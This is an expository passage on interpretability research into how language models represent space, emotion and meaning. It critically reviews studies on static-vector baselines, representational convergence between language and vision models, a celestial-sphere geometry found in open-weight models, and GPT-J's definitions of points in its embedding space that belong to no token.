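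The comparison also favours the article vectors. Each one is already matched to the right place, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. The vectors were also learned from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets, so Barenholtz calls them an existence proof rather than a fair competitor. They show that fixed associations can support most of this decoding once the intended place is known.

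### Pain and emotion

Static word vectors can also reproduce some of the evidence for claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a "pain direction" in 25 open-weight models using sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". The usual score, AUC, is the probability that a random pain sentence lies further along the direction than a random control sentence, so guessing gives 0.5. On the main set of sentences, the language models scored 0.91 to 1.00 and averaged static vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88. An independent review had concluded that the separation wasn't lexical because simple keyword methods reached only 0.73.

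Tagliabue and colleagues also argued that pain was distinct from fear, because the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12. In a later version they showed that this low similarity depended on subtracting control sentences that included fear. When they used neutral sentences as the baseline, the similarity rose to 0.58. With static vectors it rises in the same way, to between 0.54 and 0.61. Static vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas every language model separated the two. This difference is better evidence than the original scores that language models capture more than static vectors do.

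For emotions, Barenholtz followed the method of Sofroniew and colleagues, whose prompt forbade the story writer to name the emotion. Their stories, written by Claude, are not public, so this test used 709 stories that another researcher had generated with a small Qwen model. Static vectors identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51% of held-out stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Directions built only from the twelve emotion words were correct for 28 to 33%. Stories that avoid naming an emotion evidently still contain many of the words usually associated with it. Because the stories differ, these scores can't be compared directly with Claude's.

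### Is it still a map?

Gurnee and Tegmark offered their probes as evidence that language models learn something more coherent than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Barenholtz has shown that decoding alone can't distinguish the two, because a table of word statistics passes the same kind of test, though with a lower score. This doesn't show that the models have no map, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does.

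Llama-2-7B's median error is less than a third of the article vectors', without any help in identifying the place. A defender of the map can cite the transformer's greater precision as evidence, but the comparison can't establish its cause. Llama-2 learned from far more text, and finer word associations might reduce the errors just as a map would.

Intervention experiments, which change a model's vectors and observe how its answers change, can also show that the model uses a structure. Static vectors have no behaviour to compare with. Barenholtz explicitly leaves such experiments out.

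The defender can also argue that a spatial layout derived from word statistics can still be a map, just as a map drawn entirely from railway timetables is still a map if the towns end up in the right places. Karkada and colleagues' theory explains how co-occurrence can produce such a layout, but that doesn't show the layout isn't a map. On this view, static vectors contain a rough map too. This seems right, but it makes "the model has a map" a much weaker claim than many readers take it to be. The claim then means only that the vectors have a certain arrangement, and leaves open whether the model has inferred anything beyond which words go together.

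Barenholtz proposes testing items whose true location or date differs from what their names and associations suggest. A Texan town named after a European city would be one example. If the model placed the town in Texas when the averaged vector of the words in its name pointed to Europe, the model would have used more than those words' associations.

### Do models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, even on different kinds of data, are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, the shadows are data such as text and images.

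Huh and colleagues' main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Two models turn the same items into vectors, and the analyst lists the k nearest neighbours of every item in each model. The score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists, averaged over all items. To compare language with vision, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and a k of 10, giving the captions to the language model and the images to the vision model. Unrelated vectors would score about 0.01.

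Language models that predicted text better tended to overlap more with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument, like the explanation of the month circle, starts from training objectives that make dot products approximate pointwise mutual information. If every event corresponded to exactly one caption and one image, captions and images would have identical co-occurrence tables, and the two models would learn the same geometry. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the argument describes an ideal case. To illustrate it, they derived an arrangement of colours from how often colours appear together in photographs, which roughly matched both the arrangement from text and the one people perceive.

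Neighbour overlap is a poor measure of overall shape. Suppose one model arranges the months in a circle and another in a straight line from January to December. With k set to 2, ten of the months have the same neighbours in both models. January and December each keep only one of their two neighbours, so the average overlap is 11/12, or about 0.92. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of months into account. It centres each model's vectors, tabulates all their dot products and computes the cosine similarity between the two tables. CKA is 0.44 for the circle and the line.

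### Disputes over the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on similarity measures even when there is no real similarity. With a fixed number of items, the centered kernel alignment (CKA) of unrelated vectors rises with the number of dimensions. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair.

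They corrected for both by shuffling which caption goes with which image and repeating the whole search over layers. This gives a threshold t that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed. The calibrated version of an observed score s is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if that is negative. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

After calibration, the correlation between CKA and a language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge only on which items are near each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

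Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, objected that 1,024 items are too few to test even that. In such a small set, an image's ten nearest neighbours may be only vaguely related to it, because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the set to 15 million items and still compared ten neighbours, the overlap between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set, the overlap stayed stable, so the two models agree on broad categories.

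A larger set makes the test stricter, because ten neighbours then cover a smaller region. But pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so strictness alone doesn't explain the collapse. Koepke and colleagues also checked newer language models against the original trend. Agreement with vision had levelled off on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, though the trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to text prediction.

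*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global. It compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using the smallest total length of links. The trees of language and vision models agreed more as capability increased, even after calibration. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

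Spanning trees are a limited test of global structure. Whether the months form a circle or a line, the tree is a chain of eleven links, and the two chains share at least ten of them. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the links shared by the language and vision models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k set to 1.

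Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the trend between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute this reversal to the search for the best pair of layers, because the score that search reaches by chance rises with the number of dimensions the vectors effectively use. With a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, calibration did not change the trend's sign. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. The safest conclusion is that language and vision models agree on coarse groupings. None of these scores tests for a particular shape, so showing that two models share a circle of months still requires finding the circle in both.

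### Translating vectors without a dictionary

Text-embedding models provide stronger evidence of agreement. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which translates one model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

Vec2vec passes the vectors of both models through a common space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and vec2vec learns to make that harder. To keep the translation faithful, training also requires that translating a vector to the other model's space and back return roughly the original, and that dot products between vectors stay about the same. This can work only if the two models' sets of vectors have similar shapes.

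Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. They then translated the vector of a new text and found the nearest of 8,192 real vectors. Across the twenty combinations in their main test, the nearest vector belonged to the right text 82 to 100% of the time. In six combinations, however, the search succeeded at least 99% of the time without any translation, so the result is much more impressive for the other fourteen. All six involve three models built on BERT, which probably explains why their vectors were already compatible.

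The vec2vec paper also emphasises cosine similarities, which reach 0.92 in its main test. These are a poor guide to whether a method finds the right text, because the embeddings lie in a narrow cone, where even wrong matches have high similarity. For one pair of models, a simpler matching method averaged 0.85 without finding a single right text, while vec2vec averaged 0.87 and found 95% of them.

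The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia passages. On medical records, their accuracy ranged from 100% for a pair of BERT-based models to 1% for another pair. Therefore, either the shared geometry is far from universal or vec2vec cannot reliably find it.

### The world or the corpus

Agreement between models makes it unlikely that a structure is an accident of one training run, but it can't show that the structure reflects the world. Two models that fit the same co-occurrence statistics should arrive at similar geometry whether or not those statistics match the world. Engels and colleagues found "winter" between December and January in Mistral 7B. Other models trained on similar text would probably place it there too, but December is a summer month in Australia, so their agreement would reflect where most of the text was written. Models could also agree on the map of a fictional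 country if enough people had written about it.

Comparing language with vision helps a little, because a vision model can learn from images without reading captions. But people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and many of their photos and much of their writing end up on the same websites. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement on categories is "expected from overlapping internet data".

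Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to two things that usually occur together, something must determine which of them it represents. One example is a direction that responds both to southern places and to words typical of those places. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures in different models can't resolve the problem, and suggests examining what the models do with those structures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no agreement on what the models would be converging to.

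A model trained only on text learns about the world only through text, so no experiment can completely separate the two. Researchers can, however, test whether a structure still appears when the training corpus changes. For example, a model trained only on Australian writing should still arrange the months in a circle, but with "winter" next to July.

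## A worked case: the night sky in open-weight models

From Earth, the stars appear to lie on the inside of a huge sphere, and astronomers give their positions on this imaginary celestial sphere. Declination, the counterpart of latitude, runs from 90° at the north celestial pole through 0° at the celestial equator to −90° at the south celestial pole. Right ascension, the counterpart of longitude, runs eastwards from 0° to 360°. Neither depends on distance, so two stars can be close together on the sphere even if one is a thousand times further away than the other.

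In July 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that language models arrange the names of stars and constellations on such a sphere. In October, Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same data and traced the shape to a symmetry. The case involves most of the problems described so far, including the choice of prompt and a permutation null that omits a selection step.

### From prompts to positions

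Berdnikov and Liokumovich took the names of 85 stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects, and put each name into 25 prompts about what lies near it, such as "in the night sky X borders". They recorded the resulting residual stream vectors in seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. All seven are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights, so anyone can read these vectors.

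The regression target for each object was its point on a sphere of radius 1. To limit overfitting, Berdnikov and Liokumovich fit the regression on only the top 4 or 8 principal components, which are computed without using the objects' positions in the sky. They then predicted each object's position from a fit to the other 187.

In six of the seven models, R² at the best layer was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the median error was between 12° and 21°. Random guesses would typically be 90° off. The R² values are far above the 0.04 expected from eight random components, so neither overfitting nor the choice of the best layer can explain them. The average constellation is about 22° across, so the map is coarse but accurate enough to place a typical prediction in or near the right constellation.

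Leaving out one object at a time is a lenient test. When the probe predicts the position of a star in Orion, the training set can still include Orion itself and its other stars. Constellation membership alone can't produce the result, because eight components can't hold 88 separate constellation directions. But leaving out a whole region of the sky would be a stricter test. Probes for places on Earth failed the equivalent test, which left out whole continents.

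Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe the sphere as, to their knowledge, the first "curved high-dimensional irreducible feature manifold". That claim needs qualifying, because *There is a globe in your LLM* had already recovered a globe of the Earth from Llama-3-8B in October 2024. The average error on held-out landmarks was 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth, or about 8° on the surface. The probe was trained on over 25,000 landmarks, far more data than the sky study had, and its author had first removed about 7,000 landmarks whose country the model got wrong. But the same landmarks also produced a good flat atlas and, unlike the sky study, the post didn't test whether the curved or the flat version described the vectors better.

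### A chart, a sphere or a map in depth

A flat chart of right ascension against declination is a serious alternative to the sphere because the two have similar coordinates. One of the sphere's three coordinates is the sine of declination, which is almost the same as declination, and another correlates with right ascension. A probe for the sphere could therefore score fairly well on vectors that contained only the chart.

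The two maps differ most at the edges of the chart. Take three objects on the celestial equator with right ascensions of 10°, 180° and 350°. On the chart, the first and last are 340 units apart, twice as far as the first and second. On the sphere, the straight-line distance between the first and last is only 0.35, compared with 1.99 between the first and second.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich used this difference in a regression on distances. They averaged each object's vector over the prompts, kept the top eight components and computed the squared distance between every pair of objects. By Pythagoras's theorem, squared distances add up over perpendicular coordinates. The table of squared distances for a whole map is therefore the sum of one table per coordinate, and they could fit

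M = β_x M_x + β_y M_y + β_z M_z + β_RA M_RA + β_Dec M_Dec + error.

M is the model's table, and each of the others is the table for one coordinate. The first three coordinates belong to the sphere, with x as the sine of declination, and the last two belong to the chart. Each β measures how much of its coordinate the vectors contain. Berdnikov and Liokumovich left out the constellations that cross the line where right ascension jumps from 360° to 0°. They also merged β_x with β_Dec, because the tables for x and declination are nearly identical and no regression can reliably separate them.

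The coefficient for right ascension was zero or negative, while the sphere's y and z coordinates had a clearly positive combined weight. Right ascension, the coordinate that distinguishes the chart from the sphere, is therefore missing from the leading components, whether declination is attributed to the chart or to the sphere.

A planisphere, the round star chart that many amateurs use, is a flat map centred on a celestial pole. It has no jump in right ascension, so this regression would not rule it out. But a linear probe could recover only two of the sphere's three coordinates from a planisphere, which would limit R² to about two thirds, and the best models score well above that.

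The other rival is a true three-dimensional map, with nearer stars closer to the centre. A literal map is unlikely because the distances of the stars in the set span about three orders of magnitude, galaxies are much further away, and a constellation has no single distance, since its stars lie at different depths. Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore asked whether an object's distance from the centre of the model's sphere tracks its real distance even in a distorted way. They removed the objects whose directions the probe predicted worst and computed rank correlations for the stars.

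The correlations were weak and inconsistent, so the models' sphere, like the astronomers', does not represent distance. Only Llama's correlation reached the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and only barely, which is unremarkable when several models are tested. How often a name occurs in text mattered more, especially for constellations, and the more frequently mentioned ones lay slightly closer to the centre. The only robust pattern was that constellations lay further out than stars.

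### What outranks the map

The sphere is often among the strongest components, but it is never exactly the first three. In many of the models, the only other direction consistently comparable in strength is one that separates stars from constellations.

To identify this direction in Mistral Large 2, Berdnikov and Liokumovich took the four leading components at layer 66. The sphere accounts for three of these dimensions. Along the fourth, prompts about constellations fell on one side and prompts about stars on the other, with the miscellaneous objects in between. Three templates contain the word "star" or "constellation" themselves, so their prompts landed in the matching group whatever the object was. The template "in the night sky X borders" also leaned towards the constellations, presumably because constellations have borders and stars don't. In layers 79 to 87, another direction that tracked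 the last word of the prompt also ranked above the sphere's components.

The choice of objects probably strengthens the direction that separates stars from constellations. A yes-or-no property varies most when it divides the items evenly, and this set is almost evenly split between 85 stars and 88 constellations. In a set of only stars, that direction should mostly disappear and the sphere should appear in higher-ranked components. An analyst who looked for the sphere in the top three components of the mixed set would have found a distorted one.

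### Asking about neighbours

The sphere's prominence also depends on the prompt. With generic prompts that didn't ask what was nearby, R² from the top eight components stayed almost at zero. R² was higher with 32 components, but still far below the score for the focused prompts, and it fell again in the later layers.

Gurnee and Tegmark, by contrast, found that asking for a location made little difference to their probes for places on Earth. The two results are compatible, because these probes could use every coordinate of the vector, including those that hardly varied. The models may well encode some information about position whatever the prompt, and the question may determine how much of the variance that information accounts for.

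The sphere could also arise without the model using a map of the sky. A prompt like "in the night sky X borders" ends just before the answer, so the model has to predict the name of a neighbour. Objects that are close together share many neighbours, so their vectors could be similar, and form a sphere, simply because the likely next words are similar. The layer results fit this explanation. Storan and colleagues found positions easiest to decode at layer 72 of 89 in Mistral Large 2 and layer 62 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. The geometry of colours and tastes, in contrast, was clearest in the middle layers. Prompts that require a position but not the name of a neighbour would help to distinguish the two explanations.

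### Reciting coordinates without a sphere

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also asked the models directly for the right ascension and declination of the 100 objects that aren't constellations. All the tested models with a thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, gave most of the positions to within 1°. The scores are slightly inflated because some models used up their reasoning budget on obscure stars, and those stars weren't counted. Even so, the answers were more than ten times as accurate as the map.

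Part of this gap comes from the probe, which has only eight components and was trained on only 187 objects. But the layout still seems too coarse for a model to read coordinates from it to within 1°. A simpler explanation is that the models recall the coordinates from catalogues and reference pages, and that this ability depends little on the sphere.

The exception among the seven models, gpt-oss-120b, supports this, since it recites coordinates well despite having by far the weakest sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich considered whether their plain-text prompts caused the weak sphere, because OpenAI trained the model on text in a conversation format called harmony. When they put the prompts into that format, the sphere became even harder to decode, and they leave the exception unexplained.

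Even in gpt-oss-120b, where the result is weakest, the vectors contain information about the sky, though something else mainly organises them. In the reanalysis by Storan and colleagues, 16 components predicted position with an R² of 0.63 on the objects used for the fit, compared with about 0.09 expected from random components.

### Spherical harmonics

Storan and colleagues try to explain the sphere with the reasoning that Karkada and colleagues used for the circle of months. That reasoning also applies to the sky if the similarity between two objects depends only on the angle between them. The waves are then spherical harmonics, the basic patterns of high and low values on the surface of a sphere.

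The patterns are grouped by degree. The single pattern of degree 0 has the same value everywhere, and centring removes it. The three patterns of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z. For example, x is 1 at the north celestial pole, 0 along the equator and −1 at the south celestial pole. Degree 2 has five patterns with finer divisions, such as 3x² − 1, which is high at both poles and low around the equator. In general, degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 patterns.

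A short argument shows why the coordinates themselves appear. Let u and v be the positions of two objects, written as arrows of length 1 from the centre of the sphere. The cosine of the angle between them is their dot product, u·v, so their similarity is some function c(u·v). Multiplying the table of similarities by the pattern x gives, at position u, the average over the whole sky of

c(u·v) × (the x coordinate of v).

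Each v has a counterpart on the opposite side of u at the same angle. Both get the same weight, so the parts of their arrows that point sideways from u cancel. The average of all the weighted arrows is therefore λ₁u, where λ₁ is the average of c(t) × t over all cosines t from −1 to 1. The x coordinate of this average is λ₁ times the x coordinate of u.

So applying the table to the pattern x gives x multiplied by a constant, which makes x an eigenvector. The patterns y and z are also eigenvectors, with the same constant, so using all three as coordinates places every object on a sphere. For higher degrees, a polynomial of degree ℓ replaces t in the average, such as (3t² − 1)/2 for degree 2.

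The invented similarity function c(t) = (1 + t)²/4 illustrates how much each degree matters. It is 1 for two objects in the same place, 0.25 for objects 90° apart and 0 for objects on opposite sides of the sky. The averages are 1/6 for degree 1, 1/30 for degree 2 and zero for all higher degrees. After centring, the three coordinates of the ordinary sphere each account for 25% of the variance, and the five patterns of degree 2 each account for 5%. If similarity fell off more steeply with angle, the higher degrees would account for more.

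In the example, the objects lie on a closed surface that curves through eight dimensions, just as the circle of months bends into a saddle. The surface appears as a round ball when an analyst keeps three of the eight. The models therefore place the sky on a "sphere" in the sense that the surface has the same closed shape as the celestial sphere and objects on it have the same neighbours, but it is not a ball in the full space.

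### Blocks of components

Berdnikov and Liokumovich released 16 principal components for each layer, and Storan and colleagues averaged these over the prompts. Their theorem concerns tables of word counts, so for the language models they used dot products between the objects' vectors instead. They also gave less weight to objects in crowded parts of the sky, since the theory assumes even coverage.

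They first tested whether the dot products depend only on angle by sorting the pairs of objects into 10° bins and predicting each dot product from its bin's average. The table gives the R² of this prediction at each model's best layer and the R² for decoding position from the 16 components. The decoding R² was not computed on held-out data.

| Model | Dot products predicted from angle | Position decoded |
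|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.581 | 0.928 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.490 | 0.905 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.484 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.440 | 0.865 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.395 | 0.898 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.238 | 0.836 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.072 | 0.634 |

Shuffling the objects in Mistral Large 2 reduced the first score to 0.002, so angle matters strongly. But even in the best model, more than 40% of the variation in the dot products comes from something other than angle. By comparison, the corresponding symmetries accounted for 87% of the table for months and 82% of the one for Bach's chords. The star-constellation direction must explain some of the difference.

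The theory predicts a block of three components of degree 1, then five of degree 2 and seven of degree 3. Storan and colleagues labelled each component with the degree that accounted for most of it. In Mistral Large 2, components 1 to 4 had degree 1, components 5 to 8 had degree 2, and degree 3 came next. They attribute the extra component in the first block to the star-constellation direction, which mixes with the sphere. Five of the seven models had strong blocks, though with some components out of order. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and the order in gpt-oss-120b was scrambled.

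To compare individual objects, they searched the first four components of Mistral Large 2 for the three dimensions in which the objects lay closest to a sphere, then rotated the result to match the real sky. The cosine similarity between an object's position in the model and its true position averaged 0.92. The same search with shuffled objects gave 0.12. They also looked for the five patterns of degree 2 in components 5 to 12 and got 0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects. The original study had not looked for this finer structure, so the second result is a successful prediction.

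It is weaker evidence about the cause. Whatever its source, smooth similarity produces harmonics on a sphere, just as it produces waves and arches along a line. The blocks would appear if the models had learned word counts from stargazing books, if they had computed positions from memorised coordinates, or if nearby objects merely required similar next-word predictions. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from the text.

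### Four old star guides

Storan and colleagues looked for this evidence in 24 public-domain astronomy books. Some astronomy books lead the reader across the sky from one object to the next, so objects that are close in the sky should appear close together in the text. Many others are organised around myths, telescopes or a few famous constellations.

They chose four books with 131,000 tokens in total, in which 39 objects occurred often enough to use. They counted objects up to 30 tokens apart as neighbours, built the normalised co-occurrence table and took its top three components. After rotation onto the real sky, the average cosine similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the positions. For the patterns of degree 2, the similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.27 for shuffled positions. The 0.39 is only slightly above the range that contains 95% of the shuffled scores.

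Storan and colleagues chose the books in a way that makes their main result less impressive. For each of the 24 books, they computed the correlation between its co-occurrence table and the cosines of the true angles, which form the table a perfect sphere would produce. They kept the book if a permutation test gave p < 0.05. This criterion measures how closely a book's word counts resemble a sphere, and they then tested for a sphere in the books that passed. They acknowledge that a book could hardly show the structure without passing, but point out that passing doesn't guarantee it.

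With 24 books and a threshold of 0.05, about one should pass by luck. Four passed, and if no book had any relation to the sky, four or more would pass about 3% of the time. Their p-values were also much lower than the threshold, at about 0.01 or less. Two of the four books are by the same author, so they may not count as separate successes, but luck is still unlikely to explain all four. The word counts in some star guides very probably do reflect the layout of the sky.

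The selection makes it hard to judge how strong the sphere is. The null of 0.22 comes from shuffling the objects' positions with the four books already fixed. A fair null would shuffle the positions first, choose books from all 24 by the same criterion, and then measure the sphere. The chosen books would be those that happened to fit the shuffled positions, so this null would be higher than 0.22. A cleaner design would choose the books using half of the objects and measure the sphere with the other half, or pick the guided tours from their tables of contents before computing anything.

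Storan and colleagues attribute the weaker sphere in the books to the small amount of text. They assumed that the relation between co-occurrence and angle fitted to the four books was correct, and used it to simulate word counts for larger collections. The simulated sphere became as clear as the one in Mistral Large 2 at 32 to 64 times the original size, or about 4 to 8 million tokens. A large language model's training data could easily include that much text about stargazing. The real books scored higher than about 93% of simulated collections of their own size, as might be expected given that they were selected for a good fit. A lack of data could therefore account for the gap between the books and the model, provided that the extra text was as well organised as the chosen guides.

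That assumption matters because Storan and colleagues found no sign of the sky in ordinary text. When they applied the same criterion to the 17 million words of Wikipedia in which they had found the circle of months, the correlation was 0.01. They attribute this to words with other meanings, such as "Algol", "peacock" and "mimosa". A language model can use context to tell the star Algol from the programming language of the same name, so it may pick up a signal that simple word counts miss. Still, the evidence that word counts explain the sky is weaker than it is for the months, whose circle appears in almost any English text.

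### How much of the map was in the text

The sphere is unintended in the sense that no term in the training objective refers to the sky, but it is much harder to argue that the training text lacked the map. The models can recite the coordinates, and reference works also state the relation used in the prompts. For instance, Wikipedia's article on each constellation lists the constellations that border it.

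Such lists may be enough for a model to form a sphere, because there is essentially only one way to fit the 88 constellations together once it is known which border which, and the result is a closed surface like the celestial sphere. A model could therefore learn each list as a separate fact and end up with vectors on a sphere, even if no sentence in its training data described the whole arrangement. The same lists would create the co-occurrences on which Storan and colleagues base their explanation, so the two accounts overlap.

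The evidence therefore supports only a narrow claim about what was absent from the training text. The text almost certainly contained the neighbours and the coordinates, and training added a common arrangement in which they fit together. To find out which source matters most, researchers would have to retrain a model with the lists of borders, the coordinates or the guided tours removed in turn.

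## GPT-J's definitions of empty points, and directions built from tarot cards

In a series of posts on the LessWrong forum, Watkins, one of the two researchers who discovered glitch tokens, asked GPT-J to define points in its embedding space that belong to no token. Watkins had no known structure to look for. The same few subjects recurred in the definitions, including group membership, churches, royalty, holes and small round objects. In the first post, *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023), Watkins tentatively called this a primitive ontology, meaning an inventory of the basic kinds of thing, arranged in layers around the centroid. Later posts use the phrase "stratified ontology". In 2024 Watkins also moved ordinary words along directions built from tarot cards. Both studies produced patterns that are easy to interpret, but the patterns could come from the embedding space, the prompt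 or the interpreter.

### Defining a point that isn't a word

GPT-J accepts any vector in place of a token embedding. Watkins picked a random direction from the centroid, took the noken at a chosen distance along it, and inserted it into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is". The model then completed the sentence by repeatedly adding the most likely next token.

The idea came by accident from earlier experiments in which Watkins shifted the embedding of " hatred" to stop GPT-J from recognising its first letter. Small shifts left GPT-J's definition of the word intact, but larger ones changed it to "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Shifts in random directions had the same effect on other words.

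For the main survey, Watkins sampled 100 nokens at each of 112 distances, from 0.018 to about 22,000. That makes 11,200 definitions, although Watkins also mentions 6,000 outputs without explaining the difference. The larger number is probably right, since Watkins describes the data file as 112 lists of 100 definitions.

| Distance from the centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
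| 0.5 | A person who is a member of a group |
| 1, where most tokens lie | Mostly groups, with some definitions about authority, states of being or the ability to do something |
| 2 to 200 | Small, round, flat or pointed things, holes, animals, plants, wood, metal and cloth |
| Beyond 500 | A member of a group with some common characteristic |

The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region where the tokens lie. Inside that region they were repetitive. In a later sample of 1,000 nokens at distances between 0.9 and 1.1, 63% of the definitions were about membership.

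Watkins read the definitions first and then compiled lists of keywords to count each theme. Some of the counts are probably too high. Watkins describes a match as a definition that "contained" the keyword, and a plain text search would count "striking" as royalty because it contains the keyword "king", and "Church of England" as landscape because it contains "land". The evidence for the themes doesn't depend on these counts, because the posts quote many examples of each.

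### One cloud, not two shells

Part of the original description has a purely geometrical explanation. Watkins found that GPT-J's token embeddings lie at a distance of about 2 from the origin and about 1 from their centroid, and pictured them as lying in a ring where two thin shells intersect. A commenter, leogao, reproduced the pattern with 10,000 random points drawn from a single normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, centred away from the origin. These points also seem to form one shell around the origin and a smaller one around their own centre. Watkins agreed and added a note to the post.

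Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem connects the measurements. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin. A token 1 away from the centroid in an unrelated direction should be √(1.718² + 1²) = 1.99 from the origin. Two such tokens should be √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 apart, and Watkins measured an average of 1.419. This geometry can explain why the distances between tokens are so similar without the "kind of repulsion" that Watkins suggested.

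Two other features are not automatic. Another commenter, Dmitry Vaintrob, pointed out that the centroid is surprisingly far from the origin. This is the narrow cone described earlier, and it implies an average cosine similarity of about 1.718²/1.99² = 0.75 between tokens. The shell around the centroid is also thicker than it would be if the coordinates were independent and normally distributed. Practically no tokens would then lie outside the range of 0.9 to 1.1 from the centroid, but about 1,500 do, and glitch tokens are among the most extreme.

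### What normalisation explains

The geometry of the shells doesn't explain why the definitions change with distance. Several commenters suspected that layer normalisation was the cause. Before a vector enters a layer, this step subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates and divides the result by their standard deviation. Two vectors that point the same way therefore become almost identical, whatever their original lengths.

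Moving a noken away from the centroid therefore mainly changes its direction as seen from the origin. At distance r from the centroid, the tangent of its angle to the centroid is about r/1.718. The angle is 3° at a distance of 0.1, 30° at 1, 71° at 5 and 89° at 100.

This fits much of what Watkins found. Nokens very close to the centroid all point almost the same way, so they should get the same definition. Further out, the random part makes up most of the vector, which allows more varied definitions. Normalisation also helps explain why the origin gets a definition about groups while nokens only 0.05 away get widely varied ones. The origin has no direction, and normalisation greatly magnifies a very short vector.

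The clearest evidence comes from *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), in which Watkins followed straight lines from the centroid through ten ordinary words and far beyond. On the line through " broccoli", the definition was "a vegetable with a large head and a stalk" at every point tested from 5.9 to 94.2. Making the vector about 16 times longer did not change the definition, as normalisation predicts.

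But normalisation of the input can't explain the outermost layer. Between distances of 100 and 1,000, the angle changes by less than 1°, yet GPT-J goes from giving nokens varied definitions back to defining them as members of groups. The vegetable definition also changes to a member of a group at a distance of about 145.

A possible reason is that normalisation changes only the copy of the vector that a layer reads, while the original stays in the residual stream at full length. If the original is hundreds of times longer than usual, the earlier layers' updates barely change it, so the later layers receive almost the same vector. The posts don't test this. A test would be to shrink a distant noken to the length of a normal token without changing its direction. If the vegetable definition then returned, length would be the cause.

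The sharp boundaries between definitions are less significant than they seem. On the broccoli line, GPT-J's definition switches somewhere between 145.396 and 145.440. Because the model always picks the most likely token, a tiny change in the probabilities can replace "a small" with "a person", which changes the rest of the definition. About halfway between the centroid and the token, the line also passes through a short stretch where GPT-J gives the noken an unrelated definition, a member of the British Royal Family.

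Straight lines between two words had similar boundaries. Watkins tried all 45 pairs of the ten words, and the definition usually switched from one word to the other about halfway, sometimes with a generic definition in between. Only a few pairs had blended definitions. For example, a point between " Laos" and " trumpet" was defined as a kind of trumpet used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

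### The default dictionary entry

The subjects may simply be what a model writes about when it has almost no information on the word it has to define. The best evidence for this comes from *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), in which Watkins left the quotation marks in the prompt empty.

GPT-J defined the empty string as a member of a group of people who "share a common characteristic or trait". It had produced exactly the same definition for nokens far out on the line through " transistor". The follow-up covers sixteen models and lists empty-string definitions for thirteen, all about membership. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to act as an assistant, completed about ten versions of the prompt with "a person who is not a member of the clergy". When the prompt began "According to my dictionary", it produced "to make a hole in something".

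Watkins argues that these results rule out a central role for layer normalisation, because the prompt contains only ordinary tokens. The results do show that a model can produce the subjects without receiving an unusual vector. But normalisation could still affect how the definitions vary with distance, and the broccoli line suggests that it does.

The empty string is a bigger problem for the ontology, because if the same subjects appear when there is no noken to define, we learn little about that region of the embedding space from finding them at a noken. Watkins comes close to saying this when comparing the model to someone guessing the meaning of a word they can't see or hear, but also suggests that the guesses may reveal how the model organises its understanding of the world.

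Results from other prompts count against that suggestion. An appendix to *Mapping the semantic void* repeats the experiment with "According to the dictionary, '…' means". At a distance of 0.1, about 90% of the definitions were "'to be' or 'to become'", and none were about groups. Naming the Oxford English Dictionary instead changed most of them to "'to be' or 'to have'". A small change in wording should not turn an ontology centred on groups into one centred on being. At distances of 2 to 100, the three prompts gave much more similar results, but all three ask for a dictionary definition. One commenter suggested placing the noken in a story instead, which would be a better test.

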